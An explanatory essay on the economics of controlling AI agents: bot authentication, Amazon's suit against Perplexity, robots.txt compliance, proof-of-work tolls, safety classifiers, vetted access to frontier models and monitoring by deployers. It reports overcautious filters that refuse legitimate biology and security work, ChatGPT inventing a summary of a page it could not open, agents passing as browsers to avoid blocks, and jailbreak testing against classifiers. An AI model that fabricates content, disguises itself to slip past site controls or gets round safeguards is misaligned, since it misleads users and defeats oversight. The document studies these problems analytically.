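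Web Bot Auth, which the internet company Cloudflare proposed in 2025, replaces the typed name with a cryptographic signature. An agent's operator creates a pair of matching keys, keeps the private key secret, and posts the public key at a known web address. The agent signs each request with the private key and includes the public key's address. The site then uses the public key to check the signature. A forger cannot produce a valid signature without the private key, and signing costs almost nothing. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent already signs its requests this way.

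A signature shows who sent a request, but the site can still refuse it. An unsigned request could come from a person, since people's browsers do not sign theirs, so a shop that rejected all unsigned requests would lose its human customers. The main drawback for an agent of identifying itself is therefore that it becomes easy to refuse. Modern Retail (2025) reported that Amazon had added ChatGPT-User to the programs it disallows in its robots.txt file. An OpenAI agent that announces itself and obeys the file loses access to the whole store, while one that passed for a browser could keep shopping. A workable deposit needs an overseer that penalises exploitative agents far more often than compliant ones, but blocking by name penalises compliant agents more often.

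Some sites want agents as customers, and a signature lets them exempt a known agent from picture puzzles and other bot tests. Amazon's own cloud business advertises this benefit to customers who run agents on its servers. Suppose an unlabelled agent gets past the bot checks at 80 shops out of 100. Labelling itself will get it into more shops only if more than 80 of them admit labelled agents.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

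Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a web browser called Comet, whose optional Assistant can find and buy products for the user. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), Amazon had asked Perplexity about a year earlier to stop using shopping agents in its store, and Perplexity agreed but started again with Comet. The law firm Ropes & Gray says that before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products would not be authorised in its store. Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the Assistant. According to Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, Amazon then tried technical blocks and a cease-and-desist letter, but neither worked.

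Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies during a case. She found that Amazon would probably win because it had not authorised Perplexity's access, even if Amazon's customers had. eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access* reports that the order barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's protected systems and required Perplexity to destroy the data it had obtained there. The order never took effect. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused it on March 17.

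On August 4 the Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction. The federal law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and the judges took access to mean entering the computer system. As they described it, the Assistant takes screenshots of the page in the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Only the browser on the user's machine exchanges data with Amazon. The judges concluded that it was the user who had accessed Amazon's computers, with the help of a tool.

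The judges had two other reasons for this reading. First, the law carries criminal penalties, so they resolved doubts against liability, and they worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary users to prosecution. Second, they found little evidence of harm. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, Amazon argued that the Assistant might not choose the best product or price, which the court considered a comparatively weak and abstract injury. The court was also unconvinced by Amazon's security concerns.

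The ruling came at an early stage of the case and covers only the meaning of access under the two hacking laws. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the judges as writing, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." A company that controls its agent more closely, or whose own servers contact the website, could still lose.

Amazon can also still set terms of service for its customers and sue for breach of contract or interference with its property. Such claims can succeed where hacking claims fail. Ropes & Gray cites the case of hiQ Labs, which collected data from LinkedIn profiles. hiQ won on the hacking law in the Ninth Circuit in 2022, but a lower court then found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended that year in an agreed judgment against hiQ, with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction.

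Amazon asked a larger group of Ninth Circuit judges to review the ruling (Mealey's, *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit For En Banc Review*, 2026), but the court left it in place on September 10 (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then changed its approach and filed an amended complaint on September 21 that relies on contract law (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026).

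The evening before, Amazon had begun blocking Muse, a new assistant from Meta, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Muse does not identify itself while browsing, according to Amazon. Manic (2026), in *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say*, points out that Amazon therefore could not name Muse in robots.txt and invoked its Conditions of Use instead. Users saw a popup stating that an unauthorised agent was violating terms they had accepted. So a site can sometimes detect and block an unlabelled agent, though this takes more work. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too. If a store blocks every outside agent it can detect, an agent gains nothing there by identifying itself.

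### Who should pay for an agent's visit

Amazon says companies that sell a service on top of someone else's store should "operate openly" and accept the store's decision on whether to take part. Its spokesperson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which have to deal with restaurants, and to online travel agencies, which have to deal with airlines. On this view, the agent's developer should bear the cost of getting permission. Amazon also told reporters that Muse appears to capture and store customers' login details, and that agents bypass the personalised parts of its pages. Meta had already said that Muse cannot see people's passwords.

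Perplexity replies that an agent has the same permissions as the person using it (Digital Watch, *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall*). Its appeal brief accused Amazon of trying to stifle competition, promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with advertisements (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, supported Perplexity in court (EFF, 2026, *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation*). Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, favours treating agents as authorised by default, which would leave it to the website to object.

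Bandwidth is probably a small part of this dispute, because an agent that buys one kettle loads roughly the same pages its user would have. SiliconANGLE suggested that tens of billions of dollars in advertising may matter more, because an advertisement earns nothing if no person sees it. That loss is mostly a transfer from Amazon to shoppers who would rather skip the advertisements. Amazon could try to recover it through higher prices or seller fees, and people who never use an agent would then pay part of it.

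The August ruling also shifted legal risk towards users. If the user is the one who accesses Amazon, the user may also be the one who breaks its terms. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman warns that people could accidentally incur significant liability if they had to research their permission to visit every service.

Developers have a new reason to run agents through the customer's own device. The law firm Wilson Sonsini advises them to avoid direct connections between their servers and the sites their tools visit. But websites can usually recognise an agent more easily when it connects from its developer's servers, because the developer can publish the addresses. The advice therefore unintentionally pushes careful developers towards a legally safer design that makes their agents look more like ordinary customers.

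### How often crawlers obey robots.txt

A shopping agent visits a website for one person, while a crawler can fetch millions of pages to train a language model or answer questions. Website owners have also had more time to measure how crawlers behave. A study published in 2025 tracked AI crawlers on the researchers' own test sites and found that most large AI companies respected robots.txt, but a number of smaller AI apps and a few large crawlers did not.

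Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, studied traffic to their university's websites. Over 40 days they tried different versions of the robots.txt file, from permissive to strict, and recorded how 130 self-declared bots behaved. Bots were less likely to comply with stricter rules. Some kinds, including the crawlers that feed AI search, rarely checked the file. A bot that never checks the file may still appear to follow lenient rules, so a test with lenient rules would have overstated compliance.

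TollBit, which charges AI companies for access to publishers' pages, estimated that about 13% of AI bot requests ignored robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, up from 3.3% at the end of 2024. TollBit profits when publishers worry about this, but its estimate and the university study both count only bots that can be recognised. They miss most crawlers that pass for browsers, so actual compliance is likely to be lower than these figures suggest.

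Part of the disagreement is over whom the rules cover. According to Google's documentation, its fetchers generally ignore robots.txt when a user has asked for the page, on the reasoning that the user could have opened it in a browser. Perplexity makes a similar argument about Amazon. A publisher might see no difference between these fetches and other automated ones, since the page reaches an AI system either way and the reader may never visit.

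### What obedience costs

Reputable news sites are much more likely to refuse AI crawlers than sites known for misinformation. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared the robots.txt files of the two groups and found that 60.0% of the reputable sites disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The reputable sites named 15.5 AI crawlers on average, and the misinformation sites fewer than one. The share of reputable sites refusing AI crawlers rose from 23% in September 2023 to nearly 60% in May 2025.

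Suppose a crawler wants to read 900 reputable sites and 100 misinformation sites, and every site that disallows any AI crawler disallows this one. If it obeys, it can read 360 of the reputable sites and about 91 of the misinformation sites. Misinformation sites then make up 20% of its sources, up from 10%. The 20% is an upper limit, because a site that refuses one company's crawler may admit another's. A crawler that ignores the rules keeps the original mix and faces no penalty. The result resembles Akerlof's used-car market, in which the better cars are withdrawn and the worse ones stay, except that here only the compliant crawler is limited to what remains.

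Respecting opt-outs from crawling can make a company's model noticeably worse, depending on the subject. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec et al., 2025) compared language models trained with and without pages whose owners had opted out. Leaving those pages out barely affected general knowledge, but excluding the major publishers reduced performance in specialised fields such as biomedical research. The models were small, with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). General knowledge is also repeated across the web, so a model can learn most facts from sites that still allow crawlers. The latest news is harder to find elsewhere, so respecting opt-outs probably hurts an assistant that answers questions about current events more than it hurts a model in training.

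Users can also lose out when a site blocks an AI agent. Willison recounts that the editor of The Verge asked ChatGPT to summarise one of his own articles, which the site's robots.txt file had put off limits. ChatGPT invented a summary. If it had honestly said that it could not open the page, the user would only have gone without a summary.

Companies can recover some of what they give up if they pay publishers for licences. Since 2025, Cloudflare has also let websites charge crawlers for each page. It asks crawlers to identify themselves with signed requests before they pay, so only companies willing to identify themselves are charged.

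Blocking crawlers can also hurt the publisher. Zhao and Berman (2025), in *The Impact of LLMs on Online News Consumption and Production*, compared publishers that blocked AI crawlers with others that did not, before and after the blocking began. Large publishers that blocked crawlers lost 23% of their total traffic and 14% of their visits by real people, relative to the comparison group. The larger drop in total traffic suggests that some of the lost traffic was automated. Visits by real people may have fallen because AI services stopped citing and linking to pages they could no longer read.

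But publishers chose whether to block crawlers, and those that did may already have been heading for a decline that the comparison did not fully account for. If the effect is real, a large publisher that blocks crawlers loses readers, while crawlers that ignore its rules still get in. Individual creators often can't make this choice. In a survey of artists published in 2025, 59% had never heard of robots.txt.

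### A toll paid in computing time

A toll applies to every visitor, so a website doesn't have to rely on the names visitors give. The toll is usually proof of work, in which a visitor's computer must solve a puzzle that takes many attempts but can be checked in one step. Solving the puzzle produces nothing useful. Like the queues and forms that can filter applicants for benefits, the toll works only if it deters the right visitors.

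Computer scientists first proposed such puzzles in the 1990s as a way to stop junk email. A few seconds of computing per message would hardly affect someone who writes twenty emails a day, but it would ruin a business that sends millions. In *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, Laurie and Clayton (2004) asked how hard the puzzle would have to be. They observed that spammers often send from hijacked machines, whose owners pay for the hardware and electricity. On those machines, a puzzle limits how many messages spammers can send in a day but doesn't raise their costs.

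Some round, invented numbers show how the calculation works. A day has 86,400 seconds, so if a puzzle takes T seconds, one machine can send at most

86,400 / T

messages a day. Suppose spammers control a million machines and send 30 billion messages a day, or 30,000 from each. To cut spam to 1% of that level, the puzzle has to hold each machine to 300 messages, which means

T = 86,400 / 300 = 288 seconds.

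Someone who writes twenty emails a day would need 96 minutes of computing, which could run in the background. A small shop that sends 1,000 order confirmations a day would need 80 hours, so it would have to keep four machines busy or stop sending. If the spammers hijack another million computers, the puzzle must take twice as long to have the same effect, which also doubles the shop's computing time even though it sends no more email than before.

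Laurie and Clayton estimated how difficult a proof-of-work puzzle would have to be to make spam unprofitable, and how difficult it would have to be to contain spam from hijacked machines. The two estimates were similar. Sending records from a large internet provider showed that, at that difficulty, a significant number of legitimate senders could not have kept up their normal volume of email.

Liu and Camp (2006), in *Proof of Work can Work*, replied that a mail system could give easy puzzles to senders with a good history and hard ones to unknown or suspect machines. The shop would then get easy puzzles, but the system would need reliable reputations, which require some way to recognise returning senders. The toll was attractive because it seemed to make such recognition unnecessary.

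### Anubis

The programmer Xe Iaso revived the idea in January 2025, after Amazon's crawler overloaded a server that held Iaso's code. The resulting program, Anubis, gives visitors that look like browsers a puzzle before they reach a website. Many open-source projects soon adopted it. Crawling their sites uses a lot of resources because each project's history can generate a huge number of pages. In *Amazonbot is finally respecting robots.txt*, a site owner replying to xena reported installing Anubis after a visitor took 750 GiB of data in a month. At 9 cents a gigabyte, that would cost about $72. The visitor identified itself as Amazon's crawler, but the owner could not be sure it was.

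Anubis sends the browser a piece of text. The browser adds a number to the text, runs the result through a standard scrambling function, and repeats this with new numbers until the output begins with enough zeros. At a common setting of four zeros, this takes 65,536 attempts on average. The browser then receives a cookie, a small file that serves as a pass for about a week.

Tavis Ormandy, a security researcher, calculated in 2025 what this would cost a crawler. He found 11,508 sites running Anubis and assumed a cheap cloud server that makes about 2.1 million attempts a second. It could solve one puzzle for every site in

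11,508 × 65,536 / 2,097,152 ≈ 360 seconds,

or six minutes, and the passes would last a week. Ormandy put the cost at approximately zero.

A crawler that throws away its passes, perhaps to avoid recognition, has to solve a new puzzle for each page. Even then, Ormandy's server could solve the puzzles for a million pages in less than nine hours, which would cost about 43 cents at an assumed price of 5 cents an hour. A slow phone that makes 50,000 attempts a second would take 1.3 seconds to solve each puzzle, so a million visits from such phones would take about 364 hours of people's time.

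| Puzzle | Time on the server | Cost to the crawler | Time on a slow phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four zeros | 0.03 seconds | $0.0000004 | 1.3 seconds |
| Five zeros | 0.5 seconds | $0.000007 | 21 seconds |
| Hard enough to cost a crawler a tenth of a cent | 72 seconds | $0.001 | 50 minutes |

The phone's speed is an assumption, but real users have reported longer waits. *FOSS infrastructure is under attack by AI companies* (Niccolò Venerandi, 2025) reports a case at GNOME, a project that makes a desktop for Linux computers. When many people opened a shared link at once, they received harder puzzles, and one person on a phone waited about two minutes. Laurie and Clayton's difficulty applies here in a slightly different form, because a crawler's operator can rent a fast computer cheaply enough that there is no need to steal one.

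Anubis has nonetheless stopped a lot of traffic. Venerandi reports that GNOME received about 81,000 requests in two and a half hours, and that only 3% passed the puzzle. Most of the rest probably came from crawlers not built to run the necessary code, though some must have come from people who gave up or whose browsers failed. The obstacle for crawler operators was the inconvenience of adapting, which they face only once. In August 2025 Codeberg, a non-profit that hosts software projects, reported that AI crawlers now seemed able to solve the puzzles.

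The page that visitors see while they wait describes Anubis as a compromise, with a computing load that is negligible for one person but adds up for a mass crawler. It also calls the puzzle a placeholder, meant to allow time to find better ways of spotting automated browsers, so that visitors who are probably human need not see it. The maintainers later added a test that works without JavaScript, the programming language that runs in web pages, which some people switch off for security.

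Ormandy's arithmetic is a strong objection to the claim that the cost adds up. The case for a stopgap is stronger, since a volunteer whose server is failing under the load may reasonably accept delaying each reader by a second. But as more crawlers adapt, the delay falls increasingly on people.

### Access without a name

Both approaches leave honest operators with a poor choice. An agent that identifies itself may be refused by a competitor, and its visits can reveal what its user reads and buys. An agent that stays anonymous faces the same puzzles and suspicion as everyone else. A July 2026 proposal for anonymous bot authentication is meant to let sites grant access without tying requests to a named sender.

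A cryptographic method that websites already use to spare some human visitors repeated tests can also show that an agent's operator has been checked, without identifying the operator. An issuer that both sides trust checks the operator once and agrees to sign a fixed number of digital tokens. The operator disguises each token before the issuer signs it and removes the disguise afterwards, which leaves the signature valid. When the agent spends a token at a website, the site can confirm that the issuer signed it, but neither the site nor the issuer can tell which operator it came from.

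With these tokens, Amazon could limit how many pages agents fetch, but it could not block Perplexity's agent specifically. It could still reject every token, or every token from a particular issuer. The issuer would have to pay for the checks and would probably charge operators for them, which a large company could afford more easily than someone running a single agent. If major websites trusted only a few issuers, those issuers could become gatekeepers themselves.

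Anonymity also makes punishment harder. Suppose an operator receives 1,000 tokens a day and misuses one. The site can cancel that token, but it cannot tell the issuer whom to cut off, so the operator keeps the other 999. Smaller allowances limit the damage, but they also limit honest operators with a lot of work to do. Another design returns a token's value only after a visit without trouble, so an abusive agent gradually runs out.

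As long as people can browse without tokens, an exploitative agent can do the same by passing for a person. Honest operators will have a reason to collect tokens only if websites give token holders something that other visitors do not get, such as faster access or a page without a puzzle.

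## Safety filters and vetted access to frontier models

A website may not know that a visitor is an AI agent, but the company that runs the agent's underlying model sees every request the agent sends to the model. That company can refuse to help with a cyberattack before the attack reaches anyone. Developers of frontier models, the most capable AI systems, filter everyone's requests but exempt some users from part of the filter after checking who they are.

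### What a filter does

The filter is an AI model. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) described the filters they built at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. They began with a "constitution", a list of what users may and may not get help with. The version for chemical weapons permits explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals. The researchers had a language model write many examples of permitted and forbidden content, then trained two filters on them. One checks the user's request, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it and stops it partway if it seems to be turning harmful.

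Safety filters burden ordinary users because they need extra computing, can delay answers, and block some harmless requests. Checking an answer as it appears limits the delay, because the user doesn't have to wait for the filter to read the finished text.

False positives were the biggest problem at first. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past the safeguards on nearly every question in a subject. After an estimated 3,000 hours or more of attempts, nobody had found one. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website, which made it unusable as a product.

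An improved version of the filters cut the success rate of test jailbreaks from 86% to under 5% and raised refusals on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in the sample of 5,000. Anthropic notes that this increase was not statistically significant, though it was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. Refusals also depended on how much the constitution covered. When it covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as chemical ones, the filters refused about 1.74% of traffic.

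The improved filters added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, removed most of this cost by running a cheap check on all traffic and a closer one only on suspicious traffic. The cheap check, called a probe, reuses numbers that the model already computes as it writes. It sent about 5.5% of traffic on to a more expensive filter. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the total overhead at roughly 1% for traffic to its Claude Opus 4.0 model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces this two-stage approach to a 2001 method for detecting objects in images.

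If a developer passed the whole overhead on to customers, a company that spent $10,000 a month on an unfiltered model would pay about $2,370 more each month with the earlier filters and about $100 more with the new ones. The percentage increase would be the same for harmless and harmful customers.

In a month-long trial on live traffic, the new system refused 0.05% of requests, which Anthropic reports as an 87% drop from the earlier 0.38%. The drop is smaller in Cunningham and colleagues' paper, which lists 0.073% for a version of the older design and slightly under 0.04% for two intermediate designs. The final design's main advantages were therefore lower cost and better resistance to jailbreaks.

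### Fifty false alarms for each harmful request

Harmful requests are rare, so even an accurate filter can be wrong most of the times it blocks something. Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, and a filter catches 95% of harmful requests but wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. Out of a million requests, 100 are harmful and the filter catches 95 of them. It also flags

999,900 × 0.005 ≈ 5,000

legitimate requests, or about 50 for each harmful one. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.05% would reduce this to about 5. If only 1 request in 100,000 were harmful, the ratio would return to about 50, even with the better filter.

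Even when the average rate is 0.5%, false alarms can also fall mostly on a few people. Suppose biologists and chemists send 1% of the million requests, and all 5,000 false alarms fall on them. The filter then blocks half of their legitimate requests, and other users never notice.

Agents run into filters more often than people do because one job can involve hundreds of requests. If a job takes 200 requests and each has an independent 0.5% chance of a false alarm, about 63% of jobs will hit at least one, compared with about 10% if the chance is 0.05%.

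The filters burden exploitative users much more than honest ones. Cunningham and colleagues' testers made about 198,000 attempts on the final system over roughly 1,700 hours and found no universal jailbreak and only one serious weakness, which took 30 hours to discover. Jailbreaks can also make a model's answers worse. In tests of two techniques that disguise requests and answers, Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions fell from 74% to 32% with one and 49% with the other. But an attacker has to find a working technique only once and can then share it, whereas honest users face false alarms for as long as the filter runs.

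### Fable and Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to organisations that secure important software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the programme began with about 50 partners, including large technology and financial firms. In June Anthropic said it was adding about 150 organisations across more than 15 countries.

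Later that month Anthropic put a model of the same class on general sale as Claude Fable 5. It also gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model without some of the safeguards. When Fable's filters detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older and weaker Claude model answers instead, and the user receives a notice. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

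A false positive does less harm when the user gets a substitute answer instead of a refusal, but the first filters diverted most requests about biology and chemistry. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that some sessions stopped mid-task and that an observer joked that Fable still refused basic biology questions.

Willison (2026), citing a report in Wired, describes a safeguard that limited Fable's usefulness for research on frontier language models without telling the user. After an outcry, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible. A user who doesn't know about a restriction can't appeal it or switch to another tool, and may rely on the worse answer.

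The filters did not stop every attack. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief early test of Fable 5. Another jailbreak prompted the US government to impose export controls. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the models returned in July with a new filter that blocks the latter technique in over 99% of cases.

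Anthropic then narrowed the filters. An August update cut biology diversions by about 85%, according to the company's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Its *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the next version diverted about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests per session in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. With Fable 5.2 in November, cybersecurity blocks fell by about another 60% and biology blocks by about 40%, according to Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

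Multiplying these figures gives a rough estimate that about 16% of the original cybersecurity blocks and 9% of the original biology blocks remain. It is rough because Anthropic measured the changes across different products. Part of the drop came from a rule change that lets Fable look for software flaws. Anthropic says the safeguards in Fable 5.2 are still as strong as those in the previous version. If that is true, more than half of the previous version's blocks did not improve safety.

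The August change mainly helped people with medical or elementary biology questions. Fable still diverts most biology research, along with penetration testing (authorised attacks on a system to find its weaknesses) and requests to write exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw). Professionals in these fields therefore have the strongest reason to seek access to Mythos.

### Who can get past the filters

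Like the bank in Bester's model, Anthropic offers a menu. Customers can use Fable with its filters or apply for Mythos and undergo vetting. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists the same prices for both, so the time and privacy that applicants give up, rather than price, separate the two groups.

As of October 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers for security work. All applicants must prove their identity, and organisations must also prove that they are real businesses or institutions.

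| Tier | Who can apply | Work it allows | Main security requirements | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Login with a second proof of identity; access keys replaced every seven days | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Also background checks and organisation-controlled devices | Two weeks, but currently longer |
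| Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Testing power grids, flight systems and similar infrastructure | Also single sign-on and malware protection | None |

Independent researchers can apply only for the lowest tier, however good their record. A penetration-testing firm can qualify for the middle tier with one public credential, such as an accreditation or recent credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without one needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates, and a recent contract, test report or client reference. A new one-person firm would fail both the registration and two-tester requirements.

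Approval covers security work on an organisation's own systems and independent research on other companies' products under their bug bounty programmes. It does not cover work for clients, so a firm that wants to use Mythos for clients must apply separately for each service. Firms cannot yet get approval for products that let customers instruct the model directly, which rules out many security agents. Members must also normally let Anthropic retain their data to look for misuse, which may be awkward for firms that handle other companies' unpatched flaws.

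Access has also depended on location. In September, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations, and Anthropic was working with the US government to extend access to more organisations in the US and abroad. A separate programme for life scientists had just enrolled its first participants.

Pogorelec reports that companies on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can use Mythos 5.2 without applying to join the programme, through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws and tracks repairs. They get help with defence but not general access to the model.

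OpenAI runs a similar scheme. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that Trusted Access for Cyber began in February with automated identity checks and later added tiers for people willing to prove they work in defence. OpenAI now calls it Daybreak Access, with Blue and Red tiers. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individuals must show government identification and, since September 1, log in with a hardware-backed passkey. Those who don't comply return to ordinary access.

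Even a basic identity check can exclude people. When OpenAI announced identity checks for organisations that wanted its latest models, Forrester predicted in *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models* that the company would accept photo identification only from permitted countries.

Vetting works to the extent that honest professionals can easily prove who they are and attackers can't or don't want to. Certificates and client references are harder to produce in bulk than new accounts. But they only show what applicants have done, and a well-funded attacker could set up a company and hire qualified staff. An attacker could also steal an approved account, which explains the strict login rules. Both companies can withdraw access, so an organisation that has spent weeks getting approved has something to lose.

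### Moving to open-weight models

Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters, so people can run the models on their own computers and alter or remove the safeguards. These models are an obvious unmonitored alternative for someone whose work is blocked by another model's filters.

The evidence that filters push researchers in this direction is anecdotal. In *Tamnoon Accepted into Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program (CVP)*, Segal (2026) calls default safeguards "a real barrier" for security teams that study how attackers work. Segal runs Tamnoon, a cloud security company, and wrote the post to announce its admission to Anthropic's programme. The post documents a firm that applied for access rather than one that left, and it does not show how many others have changed models. By publicising its approval, Tamnoon also treated vetting as something that might impress customers, much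 as an honest seller in Akerlof's market would welcome a credible guarantee.

An open-weight model can be worse than Fable and still be useful to a blocked researcher, as long as it beats the older Claude model that answers diverted requests by enough to justify the trouble of setting it up. Many researchers could keep Fable for ordinary work and use the open-weight model for requests that would be diverted. Anthropic would lose few customers but would no longer see the requests it most wanted to monitor. Exploitative users can make the same switch, and they have more to gain from leaving no record.

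Researchers could use Anthropic's changes to its filters to partly test whether blocked biologists had been taking their questions elsewhere. If they had, biology traffic should have risen faster than other traffic after the August update. A rise could also mean that people were asking questions they had previously given up on, so researchers would need usage data from open-weight models as well.

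### Why laboratories accept the costs

Anthropic's main argument is that a crude filter let it release Fable earlier. It says its priority was to release the model safely as soon as it could, even if that meant overly broad safeguards. Before the release, only selected organisations could use a model of this class. The filter made it possible for a programmer who never asks about biology or hacking to get nearly all of Fable's benefits in June, instead of waiting for better filters.

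Biology is also hard to filter precisely. According to Constantin, Anthropic found in tests that Fable could give a would-be bioweapon maker "significant uplift", meaning help that makes success more likely. But making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, so a legitimate request can look just like a dangerous one.

Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* explains that early access gave defenders time to repair flaws before attackers could get similar models. OpenAI says safeguards should get stronger as models become more capable, alongside routes that help legitimate defenders work faster.

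Suppose each false positive in the base-rate example wastes $20 of someone's time. The filter makes about 53 of them for every harmful request it stops, so it is worthwhile if stopping that request prevents more than about $1,050 of expected damage. Many cyberattacks would do far more damage than that. A filter that blocks every biology question to stop one dangerous request in a million would have to prevent about $20 million of expected damage for each dangerous request it stops. That could still be worthwhile if the request had a real chance of causing an epidemic, but nobody can estimate that chance with much confidence.

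The calculation also assumes that a blocked user can't get the same help elsewhere. Anthropic made this claim about the help Fable could give weapon makers. It also filters distillation attempts, in which a competitor trains a new model on Claude's answers and may release it without safeguards. This filter protects Anthropic's business as well as the public. Once an open-weight model offers equivalent help, Fable's filters will prevent much less harm, but honest users who stay will face just as many false positives.

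## Companies that log and approve their own AI agents

A model developer's filter screens for dangerous subjects such as weapons and hacking. It can't detect whether a bank's agent has followed that bank's rules for accepting a customer, so the bank has to check this itself. *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) discusses a bank whose agents take on new clients by verifying their identities, pulling their credit histories and flagging compliance risks. As the deployer, the bank is the first to pay for storing records, running automated checks and employing people to investigate what the checks flag. It also decides which AI tools its staff may use, and staff who find that process too slow can use other tools without the bank's knowledge.

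### From log to reviewer

The bank can log every model call, reasoning step, tool use and exchange with another agent, but Srikumar and Nguyen argue that keeping and processing all of this becomes impractically expensive. Even a bank willing to pay could not collect everything, because several companies hold parts of the record and don't share them. Srikumar and Nguyen propose a common format for recording which model an agent called, which tools it used and what data it saw.

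Financial firms must also keep certain business records by law, and they are often unsure which AI outputs count. Diana, Craparo and colleagues (2026), in *AI compliance*, say that a chatbot's conversations with the public clearly count, but a draft that an employee edits and saves elsewhere may not. Some firms respond by keeping more of their AI output for longer, so a cautious firm probably stores many records that no regulator would ask for.

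A second AI model can read the logs and flag possible problems, but a person then has to decide whether each one is real. Companies have handled cybersecurity this way for years. Their analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and routinely miss the important ones. The bank's reviewers have a harder job in one respect, because they must know the field well enough to judge whether an agent's decision about an applicant was defensible or discriminatory.

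Deployers often leave out staff review time when they estimate the return on AI. Newswire's *Hidden Work and Shadow AI Are Driving Health System AI Pilots* reports a market-research survey of health-system leaders in which only 13% said they often or always include it, and 49% said they rarely or never do.

### A cost for each new client

To illustrate the proportions with invented figures, suppose the bank takes on 1,000 clients a day, 250 days a year, and pays $2 per client to run the agent's model.

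| Monitoring cost | Assumption | Cost per client |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | 20 megabytes per client, at $3 per gigabyte to process and keep | $0.06 |
| Automated checks | 20% on top of the model bill | $0.40 |
| Reviewing alerts | 5% of cases raise an alert, which takes half an hour at $60 an hour | $1.50 |
| Total | | $1.96 |

Monitoring nearly doubles the cost of running the agent, and about three quarters of the added cost is people's time. The 50 alerts a day take 25 hours to review, which requires about four full-time employees. The logs would have to be 25 times as large, or 25 times as expensive to keep, to cost as much as the reviewers. Srikumar and Nguyen's concern about storage therefore applies mainly to firms with far bigger logs.

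Suppose also that the agent breaks a rule in 2 cases out of 1,000, and that the checks catch 80% of these. Only 1.6 of the 50 daily alerts are then real, and each violation the bank catches costs

$1,960 / 1.6 = $1,225.

That is a low cost for keeping out a money launderer but a high one for catching a skipped field on a form. The false alerts also delay about 48 clients a day whose cases were in order. If the bank raises its fees to pay the reviewers, all its clients share the cost, but only those with flagged cases have to wait.

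The table leaves out the engineers who build and maintain the system. If they cost $300,000 a year, they add $1.20 per client at this bank and $30 per client at a small bank with 10,000 new clients a year. The small bank might reasonably buy monitoring from a supplier or keep taking on clients by hand.

### Monitoring in proportion to risk

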